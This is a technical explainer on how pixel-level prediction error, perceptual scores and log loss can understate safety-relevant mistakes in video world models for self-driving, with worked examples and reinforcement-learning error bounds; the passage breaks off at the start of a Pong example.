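# When pixel-level prediction error misleads about the safety of learned models

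## What do pixel-level prediction error and similar scores measure?

A video prediction model is a neural network that takes recent camera images and generates the images likely to follow. Engineers build these models for robots and self-driving cars, partly to try out actions without risking a real collision. They usually judge a model by comparing its images with those the camera then recorded and reducing the comparison to one number. The simplest is pixel-level prediction error, the average difference between corresponding pixels in the predicted and real images. Perceptual scores instead grade how realistic the predicted images look or how similar they look to the real ones. Both kinds of score measure only the images, which leaves open whether a good score is evidence that a car can safely act on the prediction.

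Suppose a model predicts the next two seconds of video from a dashcam that records ten frames a second at 640 by 360 pixels. The car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb some way ahead. With 20 frames, 230,400 pixels per frame and three colour values per pixel, each prediction contains nearly 14 million numbers, but only a few facts about the street determine whether the pedestrian gets hurt.

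### The parts of a dashcam model

The dashcam model is a small example of a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations or states from past ones and, usually, from actions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2World*, write the task as learning a probability distribution

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that step (steering, braking) and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. It is a distribution because the same past allows several futures: the pedestrian may step out or stay put. Huang and colleagues also separate the frame from the state of the world behind it, with $o_t = \phi(s_t)$. Here $s_t$ is the actual condition of the street, and $\phi$ is whatever the camera makes of it. The pedestrian's exact distance belongs to $s_t$. The frame holds only traces of it.

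Many world models compute on a compressed internal description of the scene, called the latent state, rather than directly on frames. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system, Dreamer, which learns by trial and error. Some of its parts carry over to the dashcam. An encoder network compresses each frame into a short code. That code and a running memory of earlier codes and actions together form the latent state. Before the next frame arrives, another network predicts its code from the memory alone. A decoder turns latent states back into images.

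To cover two seconds, the model predicts 20 steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. This sequence is called a rollout. An error at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4.

A policy or a planner still has to choose the car's actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Dreamer's policy is a network that trains on short rollouts of latent states and then, in use, picks each action without looking ahead. A planner is a procedure that picks actions by comparing their predicted consequences. In the dashcam car, it might run one rollout each for holding speed, braking and swerving, then choose the action whose rollout ends best. In both cases, the world model's mistakes affect what happens on the road only through the actions chosen.

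Some world models don't produce images, so their pixel-level error can't be measured unless someone adds a decoder. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, describes "joint-embedding" models, which predict an abstract representation of the future rather than pixels.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) lines up the predicted clip with the recorded one and subtracts them number by number. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th number in the recording, $y_i$ for the $i$-th number in the prediction, and $N$ for how many there are,

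$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255. If every value in a predicted clip is off by 10, the mean squared error (MSE) is 100. The MSE is also 100 if one value in a hundred is off by 100 and the rest are exact.

Papers on video often convert the MSE of each frame into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where higher is better:

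$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

$L$ is the range of possible pixel values, 255 here, so an MSE of 100 becomes a PSNR of about 28 decibels. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) points out that PSNR is useful when images have different ranges, but otherwise adds no information to the MSE.

Wang and Bovik, who work on image processing, explain why mean squared error has lasted. It has no settings to choose, takes very little computation, and is easy to minimise because its derivatives are simple. Since everyone else reports it, new results can be compared directly with older ones. Wang and Bovik also mention that Carl Friedrich Gauss, who introduced the measure, noted that its relation to the actual loss in an application was arbitrary.

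Judging images by MSE relies on strong assumptions, which Wang and Bovik spell out. The score stays the same if you shuffle the pixels of both images in the same way, add the same pattern of errors to a different original, or flip the sign of any error. It also weights every pixel equally. Wang and Bovik object to these assumptions because human vision works differently. For the dashcam, the equal weighting matters most, because an error in a sky pixel counts as much as an error of the same size in a pedestrian pixel.

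### SSIM, LPIPS and FVD

Researchers devised the perceptual scores to get closer to what people see.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small overlapping windows. In each window, it compares average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after adjusting for both. The overall score is the mean over all windows, and identical images score 1. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) designed SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how good a distorted picture, such as a heavily compressed photograph, looks to people.

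Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a pretrained neural network, typically one that classifies photographs, and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are at matching positions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) calibrated the weights on those activations to match human judgments of which of two distorted patches is closer to the original. They kept the patches small, 64 by 64 pixels, to focus on low-level similarity rather than the meaning of the picture.

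Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares two collections of clips, one real and one generated. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, pass every clip through a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the resulting features of each collection, and compute

$$\mathrm{FVD} = |\mu_R - \mu_G|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

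where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features, $R$ marks the real clips, $G$ the generated ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. They designed it to grade video generators on visual quality, coherence over time and variety.

FVD compares whole collections of videos, so unlike PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, it does not need the frame that really followed each prediction. Shuffling the dashcam model's predictions so that each one followed the wrong street would not change an FVD computed on the predicted frames alone. Unterthiner and colleagues note that including the preceding real frames in each clip can expose such a mismatch. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces some apparent contradictions in earlier research to people reading a score for whole collections as a measure of the quality of single samples.

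None of these scores accounts for what an object is or how it could harm someone. This is partly by choice. Wang, Bovik and colleagues noted in 2004 that one could give some regions of an image more weight than others when averaging SSIM, but they used uniform weights, which was reasonable enough for a general measure of picture quality.

### Three uses of a score

The same formula can do quite different jobs, and a score that does one of them well may be useless for another.

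One use of pixel-level prediction error is as a training loss, the quantity that an algorithm reduces as it adjusts the network. Dreamer's training loss includes a term for how well the decoder rebuilds the input from the latent state, which Hafner and colleagues include so that the latent state holds information about the scene. The policy never uses the rebuilt images. A loss has to be quick to compute and has to move the parameters in a useful direction, and squared error has real advantages for that purpose.

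Researchers also use these scores to rank models. Huang and colleagues compare their world model with its rivals on robot manipulation, a shooting game and outdoor navigation, using FVD, SSIM, LPIPS, PSNR and two other scores. Such rankings need care even when only appearance matters. FVD depends on the number of clips, so Unterthiner and colleagues insist on equal sample sizes. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) repeats a warning that small differences in implementation, even in image compression settings, change FVD enough that numbers from different papers are not necessarily comparable. Huang and colleagues also tested outcomes as well as appearance. They had three versions of a robot policy close drawers inside the world model, asked people to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and compared the success rates with those of the real robot.

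Finally, somebody may offer a score as evidence that a model is safe to rely on. This is a much bigger claim, because it concerns what happens when a car acts on the predictions on streets that were not in the test set. Wang, Bovik and colleagues listed the roles of an image quality metric as monitoring and adjusting quality, optimising algorithms, and benchmarking systems, and did not include showing that a system is safe. Rankings matter to safety when they are used to support this claim. For example, a team that installs whichever of five candidate models has the highest PSNR has made a safety decision based on PSNR, even though a better score does not always lead to better actions.

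### Safety-relevant variables and harm

A safety-relevant variable is a quantity whose value determines whether harm occurs. For the dashcam car, these include whether anyone is in the road, how far ahead they are, and how fast the gap is closing. Rasouli (2020), in *Deep Learning for Vision-based Prediction*, calls the presence or absence of traffic elements, and the interactions between them, essential for planning a car's actions. Engineers often divide the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A 12-metre gap closing at 8 metres a second leaves 1.5 seconds.

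A harm function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how harmful it is. A crude one for the dashcam case gives zero if the car touches nobody and otherwise gives the speed at impact. Suppose the car brakes from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared, and so needs just under 14 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead when braking starts, the harm is zero. At 12 metres, the car hits them at about 18 km/h, so the harm is 18. At 18 metres, the harm is still zero, even though the pedestrian's position has also changed by three metres. This rule ignores other harms, such as a passenger being thrown forward or a van behind failing to stop. Someone has to choose the rule, and a regulator might well choose a different one.

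MSE measures how far apart two clips are, whereas a harm function measures how bad an outcome is. The car's action connects the two. A wrong prediction hurts the pedestrian only if it changes what the car does, and a blurred prediction can still lead to braking in time. The direction of the error also matters. If the model places the pedestrian at 15 metres when the true distance is 12, the car may brake too late. The opposite error usually causes a needless hard stop.

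### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores predictions or plans against a recording that does not react to them. Every score defined above fits this set-up. In the dashcam recording, the human driver braked, so the later frames show the street as seen from a braking car. They don't show what would have happened if a planner had held its speed.

In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions affect what it observes next, as they do for any car in traffic. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from the driving-software company comma.ai, makes this point about driving policies. Closed-loop tests also make it natural to measure outcomes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes the Chinese company's driving world model, scores policies in closed-loop simulation by collision rate, scenario completion rate and time to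 collision.

A rollout is open-loop if the steering and braking come from the recording, even if the model runs on its own output for many steps. Such a test is still harder than the common practice of supplying the true previous frame at every step and scoring only the next one. Wang, Deng and colleagues count "open-loop bias" among the recurring weaknesses of current benchmarks. They would rather know whether the world a model predicts is still reasonable after 1,000 steps.

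Closed-loop work on real roads is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers often do it in a simulator, which may itself be a learned world model. Goff and colleagues trained a driving policy this way before putting it on real roads. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that a policy trained on simulated rollouts becomes sensitive to the accuracy and bias of the model that generates them. Test results depend on the model's accuracy and bias too. If a pedestrian disappears from the generated street, the policy can't hit that pedestrian, so its measured collision rate improves.

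## How can a low average error conceal a dangerous mistake?

A model can still have a low average error when a pedestrian disappears from a street it generates. A pedestrian some way ahead covers very few pixels, most frames contain no pedestrian, and most pedestrians stay on the pavement. The mistake therefore adds little to an error averaged over pixels, frames and possible futures.

### Erasing 160 pixels

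Take a greyscale image 256 pixels wide and 256 high, with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pedestrian in the distance fills a block of 8 by 20 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.4. A model predicts every other pixel perfectly but paints road where the pedestrian is. It gets 160 of the 65,536 pixels wrong, each by 0.4, so

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{160 \times 0.4^2}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00039$$

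The model that erased the pedestrian has a PSNR of 34.1 decibels. A second model keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole image too bright by 0.03, about eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Its MSE is 0.0009 and its PSNR is 30.5 decibels. The first model scores clearly better on both measures, even though it erased the pedestrian.

In general, erasing an object adds $fc^2$ to the MSE, where $f$ is the fraction of the image it covers and $c$ is its contrast. Erasing a pedestrian therefore adds the least error when they are hardest to see. A pedestrian twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall, so erasing them adds a quarter as much error. If they wear dark clothes at dusk and their contrast drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the added error falls by a factor of 16.

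If a pedestrian appears in 1 of every 100 frames in a test set, erasing every pedestrian raises the average MSE by about 0.000004. If the model's other errors average 0.0005, a PSNR of 33 decibels, the erasures lower its PSNR by 0.03 decibels. A second model that draws every pedestrian but has 1% more error everywhere else would score worse.

Leaving a pedestrian out can produce a lower error than drawing them slightly out of place. If the model draws the pedestrian eight pixels too far left, it gets 160 pixels wrong where the pedestrian should be and another 160 where there should be road, for an MSE of 0.00078. Once the sideways error exceeds four pixels, half the pedestrian's width, an empty road has the lower error. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that a forecast with a storm in the wrong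 place is penalised once for the missing storm and once for the false one, which pushes models trained on MSE towards unrealistically smooth weather. The penalty is greatest for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a displacement of 50 km is penalised 1,600 times as heavily for a thunderstorm-sized system as for a planetary wave.

Scoring only part of the image helps a little. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), an early attempt at sharper predicted video, measured accuracy only in the areas that moved. This excludes most of the background when the camera is fixed, but nearly everything in view moves when the camera is on a moving car, so background such as trees would still count toward the score.

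A trained model could therefore omit pedestrians from its predictions while barely raising its average error. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models actually do this.

### The ghost at the kerb

Suppose the pedestrian is standing at the kerb and will step into the road with probability 0.1. The model has to commit to one image. Let $g$ be how strongly it draws the pedestrian in the road, from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a solid figure, and let $E = 0.00039$ be the error from getting the pedestrian completely wrong. The expected error is

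$$\left[\,0.1\,(1-g)^2 + 0.9\,g^2\,\right]E$$

Predicting an empty road gives an error of 0.1$E$, or 0.000039. Predicting a solid pedestrian gives 0.9$E$, or 0.00035. Setting the derivative to zero gives a pedestrian strength of $g = 0.1$, with an error of 0.09$E$, or 0.000035. The image with the lowest MSE therefore shows a pedestrian at 10% strength, who differs from the road by about ten steps out of 255. If the image has to be sharp, the empty road has the lowest error.

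*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that a model that minimises squared error and outputs a single prediction will output the mean of the possible futures, which may match none of them. Switching to absolute error replaces the mean with the median, and *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* reports better results from doing so. But if a pedestrian appears in the road with probability 0.1, the median of every affected pixel is plain road, so the prediction is no longer blurred but omits the pedestrian.

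A generative model can avoid the compromise by producing a different sharp image of the street each time, with someone in the road in one sample out of ten, which is the correct probability. But the sample and the recording disagree 18% of the time, so the expected MSE is 0.18$E$, or 0.00007. That is nearly twice the error of a model that never shows anyone stepping out.

Whether the ghost is dangerous depends on how the planner uses it. Suppose harm is measured as impact speed in km/h, and a car holding 50 km/h would hit anyone who stepped out at that speed. With a 0.1 chance that someone steps out, the expected harm of holding speed is 0.1 × 50 = 5. A planner that runs a pedestrian detector on the ghost image will probably find nobody and estimate zero. To get 5, it has to calculate the harm in each possible future and then average the results, instead of averaging the futures first.

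*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) measured the effect of averaging before or after computing the cost of predicted paths. In a small simulation, a point robot had to get past an obstacle, and chance decided whether a given action took it above or below. One trained world model predicted both branches and their probabilities. When the planner computed the cost of each action's average predicted path, the robot collided in 55.6% of runs. When the planner instead averaged the costs of paths sampled from the same model, collisions fell to 0.25%.

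Blurred predictions can also make a planner too cautious. In the same simulation, when the model covered both branches with one broad bell curve, the planner had virtually no collisions but took paths about 25% longer than necessary. Huang built the fork into the simulation, so the collision figures show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. In a separate test where the two branches nearly overlapped, a single bell curve predicted as well as the two-branch model.

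### From log loss to expected harm

Researchers often judge a model that outputs probabilities by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Average log-likelihood, which is average log loss with the sign reversed, is still the standard measure for image models, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025). If a model puts a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted image, minimising its log loss is the same as minimising its MSE.

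Unlike MSE on sampled images, log loss rewards correct probabilities, and a low enough log loss does limit the error in predicted harm. The argument has two steps. Let $P$ be the real distribution of futures and $Q$ the model's. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. If a harm function $h$ always lies between 0 and $H$, then

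$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)h(x) \;\le\; H\!\!\sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\!\!\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big) = H\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because the terms with $P(x) < Q(x)$ can only lower the sum. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same bound for errors in the other direction. If a model is within a total variation distance of 0.01, the error in its expected harm is therefore at most 1% of $H$, whatever the harm function.

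Pinsker's inequality supplies the link to log loss:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, is the model's average log loss minus that of a perfect model, in nats. Together, the two steps imply that the error in expected harm is at most $H\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

This guarantee holds, but image models have far too much excess log loss for it to be useful. Guaranteeing an error in expected harm below 1% of $H$ requires an excess log loss below 0.0002 nats. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds $H$ and is uninformative.

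A serious error about harm can also be tiny in log loss. Suppose the true risk of a crash is 10%, and a model puts it at 1% but gets everything else right. Its excess log loss is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}$$

or about 0.21 bits. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If a model needs two bits for each of them, the log loss of the whole image is about 390,000 bits. Papers usually divide this total by the number of values and report bits per dimension, on which scale the tenfold error about the crash comes to 0.000001. In *StAD* (2026), which introduces a faster way to calculate such losses, the new estimates differed from those of an established method by about 0.07 bits per dimension on small photographs. That is tens of thousands of times as large.

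A test result also doesn't reveal the excess. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) expresses the measured log loss as the divergence plus the entropy of the real world, which is its unavoidable randomness. Nobody knows this entropy for street scenes, so it can't be subtracted from the loss. Comparing two models' losses cancels it out, which shows which model is closer to the truth but not how close either one is.

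*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme example of what log loss can miss. Replacing an excellent image model's output with noise 99% of the time raises its log loss by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats per image, while the losses of different models on photographs of just 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats. The same limit applies if the output is replaced with images of streets without pedestrians instead of noise.

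Theis and colleagues also point out that the noisy mixture could still be good at classifying images or filling in missing pixels. Given a real image, nearly all the weight shifts to the good component, because noise almost never looks like a photograph. But a planner that samples futures from such a mixture would still get a bad sample 99 times in 100. They recommend testing a generative model directly on its intended application.

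### How errors add up over a rollout

The bound above covers one prediction, but a car makes a decision every fraction of a second. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, extends the argument to sequences of actions.

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for each step before a crash and 0 afterward. The value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the expected sum of future rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the maximum is 20, so the value covers roughly the next 20 frames, or two seconds of dashcam video.

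Fix a policy. Let $P$ be the real distribution of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's, and let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance between them in any state. If the model has the rewards right, the real and predicted values satisfy

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]$$

Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat V(s')]$:

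$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

The first term is the cost of one wrong prediction. By the total variation argument it is at most $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the error inherited from later steps, which is at most $\gamma\delta$ if $\delta$ is the largest value error in any state. So $\delta \le \gamma\tau/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\delta$, and rearranging gives

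$$\delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh share $\tau$ of the probability at every step, even once there is no correctly placed probability left. With correct rewards, their replacement is

$$\delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}$$

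The table gives both bounds as a percentage of the maximum value, at ten frames a second.

| Time covered | Discount $\gamma$ | Error per step $\tau$ | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.95 | 0.001 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 seconds | 0.95 | 0.01 | 19% | 16% |
| 10 seconds | 0.99 | 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 10 seconds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 0.99 | 0.05 | 495% | 83% |

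Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound, which proves that the bound cannot be improved. In one world, a state earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever. In the other, each step also has a probability $\tau$ of leading to a second state that earns nothing and cannot be left. If the second state is a crash, the worst case is a world model that leaves out a small chance of crashing at every step. If that chance is 1% per frame, at ten frames per second, the real car has an 18% chance of having crashed after two seconds and a 63% chance after ten.

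Lobel and Parr show that when a model is used for planning, the policy that looks best in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound.

The proof also requires $\tau$ to hold in every state, while tests report averages over recorded data. Some versions of the lemma do use averages. The one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) takes the average error over the states that the policy visits inside the model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote another that measures the error on the training data:

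$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

$J$ and $\hat J$ are the policy's expected total reward in reality and in the model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average divergence between the real and predicted next state. The second term accounts for the new policy acting differently from whoever recorded the data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}$ measures how much the two differ. If the recorded drivers braked half the time in some situation and the new policy brakes 57% of the time, $\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}$ is only about 0.01 nats. But with $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards up to 1, the second term is about 107, more than five times the highest possible total reward.

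Dann and colleagues give a reason not to dismiss the worst case, even though a loose bound does not mean that real errors are as large as the bound allows. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition. A policy trained inside the model can learn to return to that transition repeatedly because it receives reward there that it would not receive in the real world.

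### Scoring a model by its effect on value

These bounds demand so much accuracy partly because they have to cover every possible harm function. A team that already knows which outcomes it cares about can ask for less. Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning in 2017, which trains the model to predict the value of the next state correctly, whatever else it gets wrong. Its loss is

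$$\mathcal{L}(\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\;\max_{V\in\mathcal{V}}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of candidate value functions. The maximum is there because nobody knows the true value function during training, so the model has to do well on the worst candidate. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difference from ordinary training precisely. Log loss does penalise some errors more than others, but the penalty has no connection to how much an error changes later values or decisions.

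In the dashcam example, let the value be minus the impact speed. The model that makes the image too bright predicts the correct value, so its loss is 0. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the true expected value of holding speed is −5, but the model that always shows an empty road predicts 0, so its loss is 25. This loss ranks the two models in the opposite order from MSE.

A later method, value-gradient weighted model learning, rescales the ordinary prediction loss. According to *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), the weights come from the gradient of the current value estimate, so an error counts for more where the value changes steeply. Because a gradient describes small changes, the weights probably work better for a prediction that puts a pedestrian half a metre out of place than for one that leaves the pedestrian out.

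Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a definition. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

with the action $a$ chosen by $\pi$ and the next state $s'$ drawn from the model. Many planners work by repeating this calculation. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if they give the same update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$. A planner that uses only those policies and functions cannot tell the two models apart.

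An equivalent model can be much simpler than the world. Dann and colleagues imagine a room in which a television plays static. A model that leaves out the static has a very high log loss, because it fails to predict most of what changes in the room. If the static has no effect on reward, the model still gives every policy exactly the right value.

A model that must serve more uses can be simplified in fewer ways. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that a perfect model always belongs to it. In a world with ten states and two actions, a full transition model has 180 free numbers. Two sufficiently different policies and three independent value functions leave at most 140 of them free. Ten independent value functions leave only the true model.

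They also prove that ordinary training can miss a model that would have planned correctly. This can happen when the network is too limited to represent the world exactly, which Wei and colleagues consider a normal condition in complex environments, even with unlimited data. Suppose that in the next frame a pedestrian is in the road with probability 0.1, and that an advertising screen is red with probability 0.9, independently of the pedestrian. Only the pedestrian affects harm. The network can't get both right, and training has to choose between two models:

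- Model A puts the screen at 0.9, which is correct, and the pedestrian at 0.01. Its excess log loss is 0.14 nats.
- Model B puts the screen at 0.5 and the pedestrian at 0.1, which is correct. Its excess log loss is 0.37 nats.

Maximum likelihood selects the model with the lowest log loss, which is Model A. Suppose braking has an expected harm of 1, because a van might run into the back of the car, and holding speed has a true expected harm of 5. Model A estimates the harm of holding speed at 0.5, so a planner using it holds speed. A planner using Model B, which is value equivalent to the real world here, brakes.

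Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on simple tasks, including finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models of limited size on data from random actions, then tested the resulting policies in the real task. Value-equivalent training generally led to better policies, especially when the models were most restricted. These are toy problems, but the results agree with the theory that a model with little capacity benefits most from ignoring irrelevant details such as the advertising screen.

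### When a low error is enough

A small enough pixel-level prediction error can rule out some mistakes. Erasing the 160-pixel pedestrian adds 0.00039 to the MSE of that frame, so any frame with a lower MSE must still contain some trace of the pedestrian. An average over a dataset gives a much weaker guarantee. If the average is $m$, up to a fraction $m/0.00039$ of the frames could have errors that large. To guarantee that such a pedestrian was erased from fewer than 1 frame in 10,000, the average would have to be below 0.00000004, a PSNR of 74 decibels. At that level, only about one pixel value in 400 could be off by even a single step on the 0 to 255 scale.

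Such accuracy might be possible in a simple video game with fixed rules, but not on a street, where the future is uncertain. For the pedestrian at the kerb, even the best possible predicted image has an expected MSE of 0.000035, nearly a thousand times that limit.

Ordinary pixel error is much more useful when harm changes smoothly with the pixels and depends on many of them. For example, a model might predict thermal camera images of a heated tank whose danger depends on its average surface temperature. If the root-mean-square error over the image is 2 degrees, the predicted average is off by at most 2 degrees. But if the danger depends on a hot spot that covers 1/400 of the surface, the predicted temperature there could be off by as much as 40 degrees with the same root-mean-square error.

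The general version uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* explains, if no value function in $\mathcal{V}$ changes by more than $C$ per unit of distance between states, the value-aware loss in each state is at most $C^2$ times the squared Wasserstein distance. Reducing that distance therefore lowers the limit on the value error.

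If distance means pixel distance, $C$ is too large for this to help with pedestrians. Erasing a pedestrian moves the image by 5.1 units (the square root of the summed squared errors) and can change the harm by 50. If $C$ is large enough to allow for that change in harm, it also allows the harmless change in brightness, which moves the image by 7.7 units, to alter the harm by up to 76, which is more than the maximum.

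### The price of value-aware losses

A value-aware loss is only as good as the values and policies used to define it. If a driving model learns from a reward for staying in lane, and the reward ignores collisions, the loss may not penalize it for erasing a pedestrian. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that evaluators should declare the relevant policies, value functions and outcomes in advance, because a model is faithful only relative to them. Pixel-level prediction error needs no such declaration, so it is easier to reuse for a task that nobody anticipated when the model was trained.

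The choice of policies causes a similar problem. If a model only has to predict the right values for a car that drives at walking pace and can always stop in time, it can leave out pedestrians without changing any value. The omission becomes dangerous if someone later uses that model to train a faster policy. Dann and colleagues criticise value-aware learning for weighting errors by a fixed policy, and propose training the model against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong. This needs real-world data from the situations the opponent finds, which for a car may be crashes.

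Common implementations of the value-aware loss also have a statistical fault. The loss compares two expected values, but programs often draw one next state from the model, take one from the data, and square the difference between their values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut is miscalibrated for stochastic models, meaning that the model with the lowest loss may not be a correct one. In expectation, the shortcut adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the loss, so training favours models with too little randomness.

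In the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the real value is −50 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A model that samples outcomes with exactly these probabilities disagrees with the data 18% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.18 × 2,500 = 450. A model that always predicts an empty road has an expected loss of 250, and one that always predicts a state worth −5 has an expected loss of 225. The correct model therefore scores worse than the one that always predicts an empty road, even though the loss was designed to protect decisions. The three losses are in the same proportions as those of the sharp sample, the empty road and the ghost under MSE.

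Voelcker and colleagues fix this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance from them, and subtracting it. In the example, the correct model's loss drops to 225, while the loss for predicting an empty road stays at 250. The correction does not fully repair the loss in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, because MuZero also uses that loss to train its value function. They recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss.

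They also prove that a deterministic model can predict one-step expected values correctly in a random world, though stochastic models still led to better performance in some of their tests. This is why the corrected loss is 225 for both the correct model and the one that always predicts −5. Either model would serve a planner that cares only about the average. But the deterministic model gives the same prediction for a 10% chance of hitting someone at 50 km/h as for the certainty of bumping into them at 5 km/h, and a regulator may well want to treat those differently.

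## Do learned models lose small objects that decide the outcome?

Trained models do lose small objects that decide the outcome. The clearest evidence comes from video games and simulated robots, where a missing object quickly affects an agent's score.

### The missing Pong ball

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The first to 21 points wins, so an agent's result (its points minus its opponent's) runs from −21 to 21. The ball covers very few pixels, but an agent has to see it to play.

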